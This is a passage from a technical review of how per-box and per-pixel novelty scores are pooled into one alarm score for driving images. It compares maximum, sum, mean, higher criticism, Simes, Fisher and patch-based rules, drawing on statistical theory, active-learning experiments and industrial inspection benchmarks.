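Statisticians have studied this choice as a signal detection problem, in which a large set of measurements contains either pure noise or noise plus a few real effects. *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) studies a linear regression model whose simplest case matches the example above. There are $n$ independent normal scores, and about $n^{1-\beta}$ of them have means at least $A$ away from zero, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer novel objects. Because effects can be positive or negative, the paper compares the largest absolute score with the sum of the squared scores as test statistics.

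A rough calculation explains why the two tests differ. Under noise alone, the sum of squares has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. A single effect of size $A$ adds about $A^2$, so the sum reveals it only once $A$ is around $n^{1/4}$. The maximum reveals it once it exceeds the largest of $n$ noise scores, which grows much more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For two million independent scores, the required shifts would be about 38 for the sum and 5.4 for the maximum. For 40 scores, roughly the number in an ordinary frame, they are 2.5 and 2.7, so this calculation predicts little difference between the tests.

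A plain sum works less well than the sum of squares for detecting a lone novel object. The object adds $A$ to a sum with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so to stand out, $A$ must be of the order of $\sqrt n$, which is 6.3 for 40 boxes. The plain sum is much better when all scores shift upwards together, because the shifts add up while the noise partly cancels.

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, for large $n$, the sum of squares is essentially the best possible test when at least about $\sqrt n$ of the scores carry an effect, and the maximum is when no more than about $n^{1/4}$ do. Between these limits, neither is optimal if all effects have the same strength. If $n^{1-\beta}$ scores are shifted by $A=\sqrt{2r\ln n}$, some test can detect the effects once $r$ exceeds $\beta-\tfrac12$, but the maximum detects them only when $r>(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. At $\beta=0.6$ these thresholds are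 0.10 and 0.135, so the maximum requires a shift 16% larger than the best test does.

With 40 boxes, $n^{1/4}$ is 2.5 and $\sqrt n$ is 6.3. As a rule of thumb, this favours the maximum for one or two novel objects and sums for more than about six. A direct calculation with the plain mean roughly agrees. If six of the 40 objects shift by 2, the maximum catches 36% of the frames and the mean 33%. However, the limits apply to very large $n$, and with six shifts of 3.5 the maximum would still catch more frames than the mean.

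Li and Fithian object to the assumption that all effects are equally strong. They draw the strengths from a probability distribution and show that, if its tails are at least as heavy as those of a normal distribution, the maximum is asymptotically optimal whenever fewer than about $\sqrt n$ scores carry an effect. When strengths vary, the strongest of several effects is usually large enough for the maximum to detect it. This agrees with an earlier result of Arias-Castro and colleagues for normally distributed effects.

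Novel objects on a road probably vary in this way. A frame with a horse-drawn carriage, its driver and an unusual trailer might contain one very strange box and two mildly strange ones. The theorem therefore supports using the maximum for local novelty more strongly than the older theory does, although none of these papers tested it on novelty scores from street images.

### Higher criticism, Simes and Fisher

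The maximum uses only the smallest p-value, and several classical tests also draw on the others. Let $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$ be the ordered p-values of the boxes. Higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey, compares the number of small p-values with the number that chance would produce:

$$HC=\max_{1\le i\le n/2}\frac{\sqrt n\,\left(i/n-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

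Suppose five of 40 boxes have p-values of 0.02 or less. Chance would produce 0.8 such boxes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so a fifth-smallest p-value of exactly 0.02 gives a value of 4.7. The maximum would flag this frame only if one of the five p-values were below 0.00025. For very large $n$, higher criticism reaches the detection limit over the whole range in which fewer than $\sqrt n$ scores carry an effect, including the middle part where the maximum does not reach it.

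That advantage is hard to use with 40 boxes. A single p-value of 0.00025 gives a higher-criticism value of 9.9, and about 1% of familiar frames contain a p-value that small by chance. Limiting false alarms to 1% of familiar frames therefore requires a threshold of about 9.9 or higher. The frame with five unusual boxes has a value of 4.7, so it does not trigger the alarm. It would need about ten boxes with p-values of 0.02 or less.

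A modified version counts boxes only at p-value cut-offs of $1/n$ or more, which removes these extreme values. But one box below $1/n$ is expected by chance, so a lone novel object contributes nothing to the statistic at that cut-off. Li and Fithian report that the modified version is essentially powerless when there are only one or two extremely strong signals, so it is unsuitable for finding an isolated animal.

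The Simes test flags a frame if the smallest value of $n\,p_{(i)}/i$ is at most $\alpha$. The $i=1$ term alone gives the Bonferroni test. With 40 boxes and $\alpha=1\%$, two p-values of 0.05% or ten of 0.25% are also enough to flag the frame. The test can detect a group of moderately unusual boxes, though the five p-values of 0.02 still fail, since $40\times0.02/5=0.16$.

Fisher's method adds the logarithms of all the p-values:

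$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

For independent familiar boxes with continuous p-values, $F$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, so the threshold rises with the number of boxes. With 40 boxes and a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, the threshold is 112.3. Familiar boxes contribute an average of 2 each, or 80 in total. If 39 boxes contribute their average, a single novel box needs a p-value of about 0.000004% to trigger the alarm. A box that ranks above all 999 references has a p-value of 0.1% and contributes only 13.8, far less than the 34 it needs.

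The next table applies the tests to the two cases with 40 boxes. The values for top-5, Fisher and the sum of squares are approximate.

| Test at 1% false alarms per frame | One object shifted by 3.5 | All 40 shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 51% | 6% |
| Simes | 51% | 6% |
| Top-5 | about 20% | about 20% |
| Sum of squares | about 15% | about 11% |
| Fisher | about 13% | about 70% |
| Mean | 4% | 80% |

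Fisher's method does somewhat worse than the mean in fog and slightly better on the lone object. Simes performs almost the same as the maximum here. The sum of squares does badly in both cases, so designers should not rely on the theoretical results on sums of squares when their novelty scores can only rise.

*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) compares tests in a setting closer to a frame with boxes of different sizes, because each measurement has its own null distribution. In a simulation of 10,000 counts with different expected values, about 1,600 of which departed from expectation, Fisher's method and the sum of squares performed best, higher criticism came close, and the maximum and Bonferroni detected little. This supports converting scores to p-values and then choosing the test by how many objects are likely to be novel. However, the simulated counts were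 independent, and there were far more of them than there are boxes in a street scene.

Haroush and colleagues tested the combinations on neural-network image classifiers, pooling channels and layers rather than boxes. Their method reduces each channel's map to one number by maximum or mean. It then combines the channels within each layer by Simes or Fisher, and combines the layers in the same way. The results are the shares of novel images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over a benchmark of small photographs.

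The best combination used the maximum within channels, Simes across channels and Fisher across layers, and detected 96.4%. Replacing Simes with Fisher across channels lowered this to 95.3%, as did replacing Fisher with Simes across layers. Using the mean instead of the maximum within channels lowered it to 91.1%. The worst combination used the mean within channels, Fisher across channels and Simes across layers, and detected 80.1%.

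Haroush and colleagues suggest that only a few channels in a layer react to a novel image, or that the channels are too strongly correlated for Fisher's method to work well, whereas the evidence tends to appear in many layers. A frame with one strange object resembles the case with few reacting channels. The researchers also point out that including more p-values from familiar sources weakens both tests, because they add noise to the sum in Fisher's method and increase the factor $n$ in Simes. Familiar cars in a frame weaken the tests in the same way.

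### Boxes that depend on each other

Boxes in one image share lighting, camera settings and often motion blur, and they can overlap. Detectors remove most duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes, but two boxes on one van sometimes remain. The van then counts twice in the sum, and a correction for $n$ boxes treats the two boxes as separate evidence.

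Even weak dependence has a large effect on the mean. If every pair of scores among $n$ boxes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With 40 boxes and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean score rises from 0.158 to 0.35. The threshold of 0.368, which was set assuming independence, would then flag 15% of familiar frames instead of 1%. Raising it to 0.81 restores the 1% rate, but the mean then detects the common shift of 0.5 in only about 18% of frames instead of 80%. The mean of these 40 scores varies as much as the mean of about eight independent ones. Ordinary changes in sunlight also move all the scores together, so the pooled score cannot distinguish them from light fog that shifts the scores by the same amount.

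The same correlation barely changes the maximum's false-alarm rate, which stays just below 1%. Strong dependence makes the Bonferroni correction for the maximum too strict. If all 40 scores were identical, the corrected threshold would flag only 0.025% of familiar frames and miss novel objects that a threshold for one box would catch.

Li and Fithian list this robustness to correlation as one of the maximum's main advantages, and warn that higher criticism can far exceed its nominal false-alarm rate even when correlations are very slight. Fisher's method has the same weakness, since positive correlation widens the distribution of its sum. Haroush and colleagues found that their method was weaker on a network in which each layer passes its outputs to later layers, and attribute this to correlation between layers. They rank the final score against held-out images, so they don't rely on the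 chi-square formula. The equivalent for boxes is to rank a frame's pooled score among those of familiar frames with a similar number of boxes. This calibration accounts for the usual correlation between boxes, because the reference frames contain it too, but it cannot recover detections lost to correlation.

### Evidence from choosing images to label

Direct comparisons of sum, mean and maximum over detected boxes come mainly from active learning, in which a detector helps choose which images people label next. The method scores each box for uncertainty, pools the scores into one number per image and sends the highest-ranked images for labelling. Researchers then retrain the detector and measure the improvement, usually by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how completely and correctly the detector finds objects.

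Brust and colleagues trained a small detector on 17 of the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and then used it to select images of the remaining three. They did five runs for each of two sets of held-out classes. A box counted as uncertain if its two highest class probabilities were close. They selected images in fixed groups of ten, according to the sum of the image scores in each group. The table shows the detector's mAP on the new classes.

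| Pooling over boxes | 50 images | 100 images | 250 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.7% | 12.4% | 21.9% |
| Maximum | 9.2% | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| Mean | 9.0% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| Sum | 8.5% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

The sum was slightly worse than random choice at first and the best rule at 100 images, but by 250 images the three rules were almost equal. Brust and colleagues attribute the sum's gains to its preference for images with many objects, which provide more labels per image. The maximum and mean behaved alike because most PASCAL-VOC images contain only one object, for which both rules give the same score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the rules would compare on a street image with 20 boxes.

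Haussmann and colleagues at NVIDIA had 847,000 driving images for training, with five object classes, including cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. They trained six detectors on 100,000 random images, used them to score the rest, and selected 200,000 more. They scored each image by pooling the entropy of its boxes, which measures uncertainty about whether each detection is correct. Pooling by sum gave a weighted mAP of 75.71%, compared with 74.40% for the maximum and 73.36% for random selection. But the training images contained 7.11 million labelled boxes with the sum, 6.90 million with the maximum and only 3.70 million with random selection, so much of the improvement may come from having nearly twice as many labels. The maximum also favoured crowded images, possibly because it is higher on average when there are more boxes.

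The same experiment shows why a report of a "mean" score should state what was averaged. Other scores in the experiment came from a fixed grid of image positions instead of boxes. Unlike an average over boxes, an average over a fixed grid is a sum divided by a constant, so it rises with the number of uncertain objects and favours crowded images. For mutual information, which measures disagreement between the six detectors, averaging over the grid gave a weighted mAP of 74.86% with 6.03 million boxes, and taking the maximum gave 75.30% with 4.77 million.

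Riedlinger and colleagues separated the benefit of choosing better images from the benefit of having more labelled objects. They pasted letters onto photographs, three per image on average, and compared the sum, maximum and mean at equal numbers of images and at equal numbers of labelled objects. For the same number of images, the sum was best, followed by the maximum and then the mean. For the same number of labelled objects, the mean was best for two of the four uncertainty scores, with the sum and maximum tied behind it. The sum had selected images with many objects, while the mean had selected images with fewer objects than random selection did.

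Results also depend on the detector and the score. Probst and colleagues started from 10 labelled PASCAL-VOC images and repeated each selection process five times. They tested a margin score, which is high when the two most likely classes are close in probability. Selecting images by the maximum of this score worked best, and using its mean was significantly worse. Entropy and variance scores often did worse than random selection. Choi, Elezi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling*, standardise the uncertainties before taking the maximum over the objects in an image. They say the maximum performed better than the average but give no figures.

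These rankings do not transfer directly to an alarm. A team that labels images has a fixed budget and takes the highest-ranked ones, so it needs no threshold and has no false-alarm rate. Crowded images are useful to the team because they contain more objects to learn from, but an alarm that responds to crowding makes the vehicle brake for ordinary traffic. The box scores also measure the detector's uncertainty between known classes, and a detector can confidently assign an unknown animal to one of those classes. A higher mAP after retraining does not show that the selected images contained anything novel.

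The behaviour of the rules does carry over. The sum gives higher scores to frames with many boxes, and in the letter experiment the mean gave higher scores to frames with few, as expected from the arithmetic. The rankings themselves are most relevant to an alarm that only records frames for later labelling, where a bias towards crowded streets might even be useful.

### Objects without a box

An object without a box contributes no score under any pooling rule, so an undetected fallen tree does not change the frame's pooled score.

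In their first selection round, Brust and colleagues applied the detector trained on 17 classes to images of birds, cows and sheep, which it had not learned. Some of these images produced no detections and so scored zero under all three rules. The objects in them were noisy and hard even for people to identify, while the highest-ranked images mostly showed well-lit, isolated animals. An alarm based on boxes could likewise miss an animal that is barely visible at dusk.

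The detector's confidence threshold determines which candidate boxes enter the pool. Riedlinger and colleagues used 0.5 for two detectors and 0.7 for a third, and note that the choice strongly affects the mean because a lower threshold admits many false detections. A lower threshold would also admit more unknown objects, but the maximum would then need a stricter correction.

Suppose the detector boxes 60% of novel animals when it draws 40 boxes per frame, and 80% when it draws 100. With a shift of 3.5 and a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, the maximum score detects 51% of the boxed animals in the smaller pool and 42% in the larger one. That is about 31% and 34% of all novel animals. In this example, the higher threshold needed for 60 more boxes cancels most of the gain from boxing more animals.

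Some detectors estimate whether a box contains an object separately from the object's class. YOLO, the detector Brust and colleagues used, does this, so it can report an object as unknown when the score for an object being present is high but no class score is high enough. The pooling rule would then have a score for that box. An alarm test should count novel objects that never receive a box as misses, because a detection rate measured only on boxed objects leaves them out.

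## Pooling pixel scores when the novel object is small

A segmentation network scores every pixel, so pooling pixel scores lets an object that the detector missed, such as a fallen tree, affect the alarm. However, the tree has to stand out among about two million pixel scores instead of 40 object scores, and nearly all of those pixels belong to road, buildings, vegetation and sky.

### How much of the pool a small object fills

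In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an obstacle 1 metre wide and 1 metre high covers 40 by 40 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. These 1,600 pixels are 0.076% of a 2,048 by 1,024 frame. If they have the highest scores in the frame, they make up 7.6% of a top-1% pool (20,972 pixels) and 76% of a top-0.1% pool (2,097 pixels).

Suppose familiar pixels have independent standard normal scores and every obstacle pixel scores 6. The obstacle raises the mean of the whole frame by less than 0.005. It raises the top-1% mean from 2.67 to 2.94 and the top-0.1% mean from 3.37 to 5.47. Real pixel scores depend strongly on their neighbours, so the pooled scores of familiar frames vary more than in this example, but averaging dilutes the obstacle's scores by the same amount.

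From 100 metres away, the same obstacle covers only 400 pixels, because its area in the image falls with the square of the distance. It fills 1.9% of the top-1% pool and 19% of the top-0.1% pool. A fast vehicle needs the warning at this longer distance, where pooling dilutes the obstacle's scores most.

### High scores along object outlines

The calculation so far assumes that only the obstacle has high scores, but in street images the outlines of familiar objects often have them too. Suppose a frame contains 40 familiar objects of 50 by 50 pixels, each with a 3-pixel-wide band of high scores along its 200-pixel outline. Together the bands contain 24,000 pixels, more than the top-1% pool. If these pixels score higher than the obstacle, the obstacle has no effect on the top-1% mean. A smaller pool does not solve this, since the bands around just four objects fill the top 0.1%.

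Outlines score high because a pixel on the border between a car and the road shows features of both, so the network's outputs for the two classes are close. Many networks also compute their features on a coarser grid than the image and interpolate, which can shift the predicted border by a few pixels. Human labels vary by a pixel or two along these borders, so training does not remove the ambiguity.

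Uncertainty at object boundaries can increase overall and spread over a wider area when the streets are unfamiliar. This happened when Guarino and colleagues trained a segmentation network on video game frames and ran it on Cityscapes. If the bands in the example widened from 3 to 6 pixels, the 40 familiar objects would produce 48,000 outline pixels.

Smoothing the score map, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, reduces these bands. Most neighbours of an outline pixel have ordinary scores, so averaging lowers its score, while a pixel in the middle of an obstacle has mostly high-scoring neighbours and stays high. In factory inspection, Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, smoothed their maps with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Schönfeld, Meert and Blockeel (2025), in *Tailored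 Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, used the same width and describe smoothing as a common step.

With that width, a 3-pixel band keeps 29% of its excess over the background, the centre of a 10 by 10 pixel obstacle keeps 62%, and the centre of a 40 by 40 obstacle keeps practically all of it. A 5 by 5 obstacle keeps 22%, so if its raw scores were the same as those of the outlines, its smoothed scores would be lower than theirs.

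Mixing information over larger areas inside the network can have a similar effect. In *MSFlow*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave an inspection network a step that combines features from three resolutions. On MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of factory products and materials, the step raised the average image-level AUROC from 99.4% to 99.7% but made defective screws harder to detect. The researchers suspect that features covering a large image area overshadow the screws' tiny defects.

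Edge suppression removes the outlines more directly. It finds where the predicted class changes and replaces the scores in a band around these boundaries with those of nearby pixels outside the band. Jung and colleagues added a step like this after standardisation, with little further gain.

If the band reaches 4 pixels into each object, an obstacle 40 pixels square keeps the scores for its inner 32 by 32 pixels, or 64% of its area. An obstacle 8 pixels wide loses all of its scores. Obstacles lose scores this way only when the network gives them a different class from their surroundings. If it labels an obstacle on the road as road, it predicts no border there and the high scores remain.

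### Pooling rules for pixel maps

The single-pixel maximum has no parameter. Top-k pooling averages the highest-scoring pixels, and its parameter is either the percentage of pixels to include or the matching quantile above which scores are averaged, so $q=0.99$ gives the mean of the top 1%. Top-k pooling equals the maximum when it includes one pixel and the frame mean when it includes all of them.

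The patch maximum slides a square window $P$ over the map, averages the scores inside it at each position, and takes the highest average:

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $|P|$ is the number of pixels in the window. The parameter is the window size. This rule is the same as smoothing the map with a square window and then taking the maximum, so it also reduces thin bands.

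The above-threshold average is the mean of all pixel scores above a fixed threshold $T$, or zero if there are none. $T$ is separate from the threshold that triggers the frame alarm.

The next table applies the rules to four invented frames. Background pixels score 1, the 24,000 outline pixels of the 40 familiar objects score 4, and the 1,600 obstacle pixels score 6.

| Pooling rule | Parameter | Empty road | Empty road with obstacle | Crowded street | Crowded street with obstacle |
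|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Maximum | none | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Top-k | 1% | 1 | 1.38 | 4 | 4.15 |
| Top-k | 0.1% | 1 | 4.81 | 4 | 5.53 |
| Patch maximum | 40 by 40 pixels | 1 | 6 | 1.43 | 6 |
| Above-threshold average | T = 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.13 |
| Above-threshold average | T = 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the top-1% rule, an ordinary crowded street scores 4 and an empty road with an obstacle scores 1.38, so any threshold low enough to catch the obstacle would also trigger the alarm on the crowded street. The top-0.1% rule ranks the frames correctly, but only because the obstacle scores higher than the outlines. If both scored 4, the crowded street would have the same pooled score with and without the obstacle.

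The patch maximum leaves a larger gap between familiar and novel frames than any other pooling method except the above-threshold average with $T=5$. A 40 by 40 window on the corner of a familiar object contains 231 outline pixels, 14% of its area, so the window's average stays low. The above-threshold average does so well only because $T=5$ happens to fall between the outline and obstacle scores.

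The rules also respond differently to noise. Suppose a reflection gives one pixel on the empty road a score of 8. The maximum rises to 8, and so does the above-threshold average, because this pixel is the only one above $T$. The patch maximum and the top-0.1% mean both stay below 1.01.

The patch maximum works less well when the window does not match the obstacle's size. An obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels raises the average of a 40 by 40 window to only 1.31, less than the corner of a familiar object does. A 10 by 10 window would give this obstacle its full score of 6, but at the corner of a familiar object, 51% of the pixels in such a window can be outline pixels, which raises the result for the crowded street to 2.53. Guarino and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which small patches are prone to outliers and large ones behave like the mean.

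A fixed forward camera could help a designer choose the window size. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the base of an obstacle 1 metre wide appears below the horizon by 1.5 times the obstacle's width in pixels. The designer could use 40-pixel windows around 60 pixels below the horizon and 20-pixel windows around 30 pixels below it. Averages over smaller windows vary more, so the designer would need to standardise the averages by window size before taking the maximum, as with box scores.

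Taking the maximum also requires masking out regions that score high in every frame. In the video-game frames, Guarino and colleagues found high uncertainty around unlabelled or rare classes, including the front of the vehicle carrying the camera. If the bonnet has the highest patch average in each frame, the pooled score hardly changes until something on the road scores higher.

### Monotonicity, proportion invariance and locality

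Guarino and colleagues define three properties that explain much of this behaviour. A rule $f$ is monotonic if raising pixel scores never lowers the result, so $f(U)\le f(V)$ whenever each pixel in map $U$ scores no higher than the same pixel in map $V$.

A pooling rule is proportion invariant if changing the areas of the low-scoring and high-scoring regions leaves its result unchanged. This definition applies to idealised maps in which every score is close to either 0 or 1. A local rule depends only on scores within a small part of the image.

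| Pooling rule | Monotonic | Proportion invariant | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | no | no |
| Top-k, or above-quantile average | yes | no | no |
| Above-threshold average | no | yes | no |
| Patch maximum | yes | yes | yes |

The single-pixel maximum is a patch maximum with a 1 by 1 window, so it has all three properties as well.

Guarino and colleagues show that the above-threshold average is not monotonic, using a map of 3 by 3 pixels with $T=0.7$ in which adding 0.1 to every pixel lowers the average. For instance, if one pixel scores 0.9 and the other eight score 0.65, only the first exceeds $T$ and the average is 0.9. After the increase, the first pixel scores 1.0 and the others 0.75, so all nine exceed $T$ and the average drops to 0.78.

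A similar drop could happen on the road. Suppose the outlines in the crowded street score 2.9 instead of 4. With $T=3$, only the obstacle exceeds the threshold and the frame scores 6. Light haze then adds 0.2 to every pixel, which brings the 24,000 outline pixels into the average and reduces the frame score to 3.3. The alarm could therefore switch off as visibility gets worse. Guarino and colleagues suggest that this property may explain the rule's poor results in their comparison.

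Summing the amounts by which scores exceed $T$, without dividing by the number of pixels, would make the rule monotonic. In the haze example, this sum rises from 4,800 to 7,520. However, it also grows with the number of outlines above $T$, so a crowded street would score higher than an empty one.

Top-k pooling is monotonic, but its result depends on how much background is in the frame. If an engineer crops the sky from the top 40% of the frame, the top-1% pool shrinks to 12,583 pixels and the obstacle's share of it rises from 7.6% to 12.7%. The alarm would then need a new threshold, although nothing on the road has changed. A pool with a fixed number of pixels avoids this as long as the image resolution stays the same.

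The patch maximum stays the same as the object's proportion of the frame changes, but only while the high-scoring region is large enough to fill the window. The 10 by 10 obstacle is too small to fill a 40 by 40 window, and so is an obstacle far down the road.

Top-k pooling and the above-threshold average don't depend on where the high-scoring pixels are. If 1,600 pixels with a score of 6 are scattered at random across the frame, both methods return the same values as for the obstacle, while the patch maximum returns a much lower one. Its highest-scoring window also shows where the suspected object is, which helps a planner check the alarm against another sensor.

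### Evidence from factory inspection

Inspection systems have a similar pooling problem because they learn from defect-free photographs and must decide whether a new photograph contains a defect. The MVTec AD dataset has 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images, and its defects range in size from a few pixels to almost half the image.

Schönfeld and colleagues trace this field's use of the maximum score to PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian to the image features at each position. An earlier method, SPADE, scored an image by its average distance to the most similar training images. PaDiM's developers argued that high scores of individual patches are a better sign of an anomaly, so they used the highest patch score. Schönfeld and colleagues adopt this rule because it tends to work well in practice, although they note that it ignores the size and number of anomalous areas.

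Roth and colleagues start from the principle that one anomalous patch is enough to make an image anomalous. Their method, PatchCore, stores feature vectors of patches from defect-free images in a memory bank. The score of a new patch is its distance to the nearest stored one. PatchCore then takes the patch with the highest score, $d_0$, and adjusts that score:

$$s=\left(1-\frac{e^{d_0}}{\sum_{j=0}^{b-1}e^{d_j}}\right)d_0$$

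The distances $d_1,\dots,d_{b-1}$ are measured from the new patch to the matched stored patch's nearest neighbours in the bank. If these neighbours are much farther from the new patch than the matched patch is, the matched patch is rare among the defect-free images, and the factor is close to 1. Roth and colleagues found this version more robust than the plain maximum.

The adjustment is small, though, so the final score still depends mainly on one patch. Since $d_0$ is the shortest of the distances, the fraction cannot exceed $1/b$, and with $b=9$ the factor lies between 0.89 and 1. A patch at a distance of 5 scores 4.49 if the eight neighbours are at 5.1, and 4.97 if they are at 8.

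*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) applies the adjusted maximum with $b=9$ to squared Mahalanobis distances and builds the bank with less memory. The method reached an image-level AUROC of 98.9% on MVTec AD, compared with 99.1% for the original PatchCore with a plain maximum. On three image datasets from commercial inspection of ampoules and vials, the figures were 98.6% and 99.6%. Because the methods also use different distances and memory banks, these results do not show whether the adjustment helps.

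In another of their comparisons, with the bank built the same way, replacing the Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.9% to 98.9%, and from 83.6% to 93.7% on screws. A maximum relies on the score of a single patch, so improving the patch scores can matter more than small changes to the pooling rule. The new method also took 43 milliseconds per image on a CPU alone, compared with 467 for the original, which matters for a vehicle that must process several frames per second.

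*UniFormaly* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2023) averages the highest-scoring k% of patches to avoid relying on a single patch. Zhou and colleagues do the same with pixels. They tested the rule in MSFlow by changing only how many pixels they averaged, using the single highest-scoring pixel, the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of pixels, and all pixels.

Zhou and colleagues got the best performance by averaging the top 2 or 3% of pixel scores, and they chose 3%, which gave an AUROC of 99.7%. The AUROC stayed above 99.2% for every setting from 1 to 10% but fell to 86.5% when they averaged all the pixels. They explain that the network gives high scores only to the defect itself, so when the defect is small, the low scores of the surrounding area dominate the mean.

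The mean does not always fail so badly. CSFlow, an earlier method, uses the mean and reaches 98.7% on the same benchmark, but it was designed only to judge whole images, not to locate defects. This suggests that the mean can work if a defect affects scores across much of the map, while a map that locates a defect precisely needs a small pool of pixels.

AUROC can also hide differences between rules. On the bottle images, the maximum and the top-3% mean both separated defective from good products perfectly (100% AUROC). But the top-3% mean left an obvious gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold that still works when the scores shift slightly.

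The best percentage from MSFlow, the top 3% of pixels, does not carry over directly to a street frame. In a Cityscapes frame, that is 62,915 pixels, and the 40-pixel obstacle would fill only 2.5% of them. The experiment also has no setting between a single pixel and 1%, such as the top 0.1%.

MSFlow's pixel scores also have an upper limit, because the method subtracts each pixel's estimated probability from the highest one in the map. An extremely unusual pixel scores little more than a moderately unusual one, so taking the maximum may work less well. Mahalanobis distances have no upper limit, so the best pool size for them could be different.

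*General AD* (Sträter, Salehi and colleagues, 2024) sets the pool size according to the expected anomaly. It divides each image into 1,369 patches and averages the 10 highest scores for factory defects, but all 1,369 when the whole image shows an unfamiliar kind of object. In driving, the size of a novel object isn't known in advance, so an alarm needs either several pool sizes or one that works for both a nearby animal and a distant piece of cargo.

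### Why factory images are easier than streets

Factory cameras photograph one product at a time, roughly centred against a plain background and filling most of the image. Schönfeld and colleagues note that these products usually shift only slightly between images. A method can therefore compare each patch with patches from almost the same position in the training images. PaDiM relies on this, and MSFlow gives its network the position as an extra input because all parts of one kind appear in the same pose.

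A street camera has no such fixed arrangement. Sky and road stay in roughly the same areas, but a given patch may show a parked van in one frame and a shop window in the next. The model must accept both as familiar, and the highest novelty score among familiar pixels varies from scene to scene. An alarm based on the maximum score then needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, so it misses more obstacles.

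Results on VisA, another inspection benchmark, suggest that the arrangement of objects matters. Schönfeld and colleagues tested five methods that pool by the maximum or a close variant of it. All five did worse on images with several separate objects, where AUROCs ranged from 71.5% to 94.8%, than on products with a complex structure, where they ranged from 84.1% to 98.7%. The products differ in other ways too, so the number of objects may not explain the whole drop.

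Campus surveillance video from 12 scenes is closer to street footage, and pixel scores are also less reliable on it. MSFlow's pixel-level AUROC was 98.8% on MVTec AD and 93.0% on this video, while PatchCore's was 98.1% and 91.8%. The anomalies in the video are actions such as fighting or cycling, which are hard to recognise from a single image. These figures also measure scores for individual pixels and do not test any pooling rule.

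Inspection systems can sometimes ignore the background. UniFormaly removes background patches before pooling. It identifies them using a pretrained network's attention map, which shows the areas that most influence the network's description of the image. On a street, such a network would probably treat the road surface as background, so this step could also remove a small obstacle lying on the road.

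Sträter and colleagues resize every image to 518 by 518 pixels and divide it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In a street frame resized this way, the 40-pixel obstacle would be about 10 pixels wide and 20 high, roughly the area of one patch. The mean of the 10 highest patch scores would then include one or a few patches with the obstacle, and the rest could come from the outlines of ordinary cars.

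## Weighting scores by area, class and region

Large surfaces dominate a mean over all pixels because every pixel has equal weight. Giving every object equal weight avoids this, but weighting objects by area brings the problem back.

### Area weights reproduce the pixel mean

Let object $i$ cover a set $R_i$ of $a_i$ pixels, and let its score $s_i$ be the mean of the pixel scores $u_p$ inside it. Then $a_i s_i$ is the sum of those pixel scores. If the objects do not overlap, it follows that

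$$\frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{p\in R_i}u_p}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The right-hand side is the plain mean over all pixels that belong to an object. Box scores work the same way, as if every pixel in a box had the box's score, except that pixels in overlapping boxes count more than once.

Suppose a frame contains a familiar truck of 120,000 pixels that scores 0 and a piece of debris of 1,600 pixels that scores 5. With equal weights the frame scores 2.5, but with area weights it scores 8,000/121,600, or about 0.07. A truck alone in the frame with a score of 0.07 would give the same result, so any threshold low enough to detect the debris would also trigger an alarm when the truck's score rose slightly. Once the truck drives out of view, the area-weighted score rises to 5, although the debris has not changed.

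Area weighting is suitable for estimating how much of the view the vehicle can trust. If each region of the image scores 1 when its prediction is doubtful and 0 otherwise, the area-weighted mean is the doubtful share of the image. A value of 30% might mean mud on the lens, and the vehicle could then rely more on its other sensors. But area weighting is wrong for detecting a single hazard, because an obstacle's share of the image does not determine whether it is dangerous.

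Area weights work badly when one object accounts for much of the total area, even for detecting a scene-wide shift. Suppose a frame has a truck of 120,000 pixels and 39 objects of 2,500 pixels each, all with independent scores of unit variance. The standard deviation is 0.158 for the equally weighted mean and 0.56 for the area-weighted mean, about the same as for an equally weighted mean of three objects. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, equal weights detect a shift of 0.5 in every object's score in 80% of such frames, while area weights detect it in about 8%.

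### Averages by class

With a segmentation network, a designer can also average within the predicted classes first. Let $\alpha_c$ be the mean score of the $A_c$ pixels that the network assigns to class $c$. Besides their area-weighted average, Guarino and colleagues define a balanced class average, which gives each of the $K$ classes the same weight:

$$\text{balanced}=\frac1K\sum_c\alpha_c\qquad\qquad \text{area-weighted}=\frac{\sum_c A_c\,\alpha_c}{\sum_c A_c}$$

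Both leave out the background class. By the same identity as for objects, the area-weighted version is the plain mean over all foreground pixels.

A third rule uses the predicted classes only to set the size of a top-k pool. If 10% of the pixels are classified as foreground, the rule averages the highest 10% of scores. Those scores can come from anywhere in the frame, including the background.

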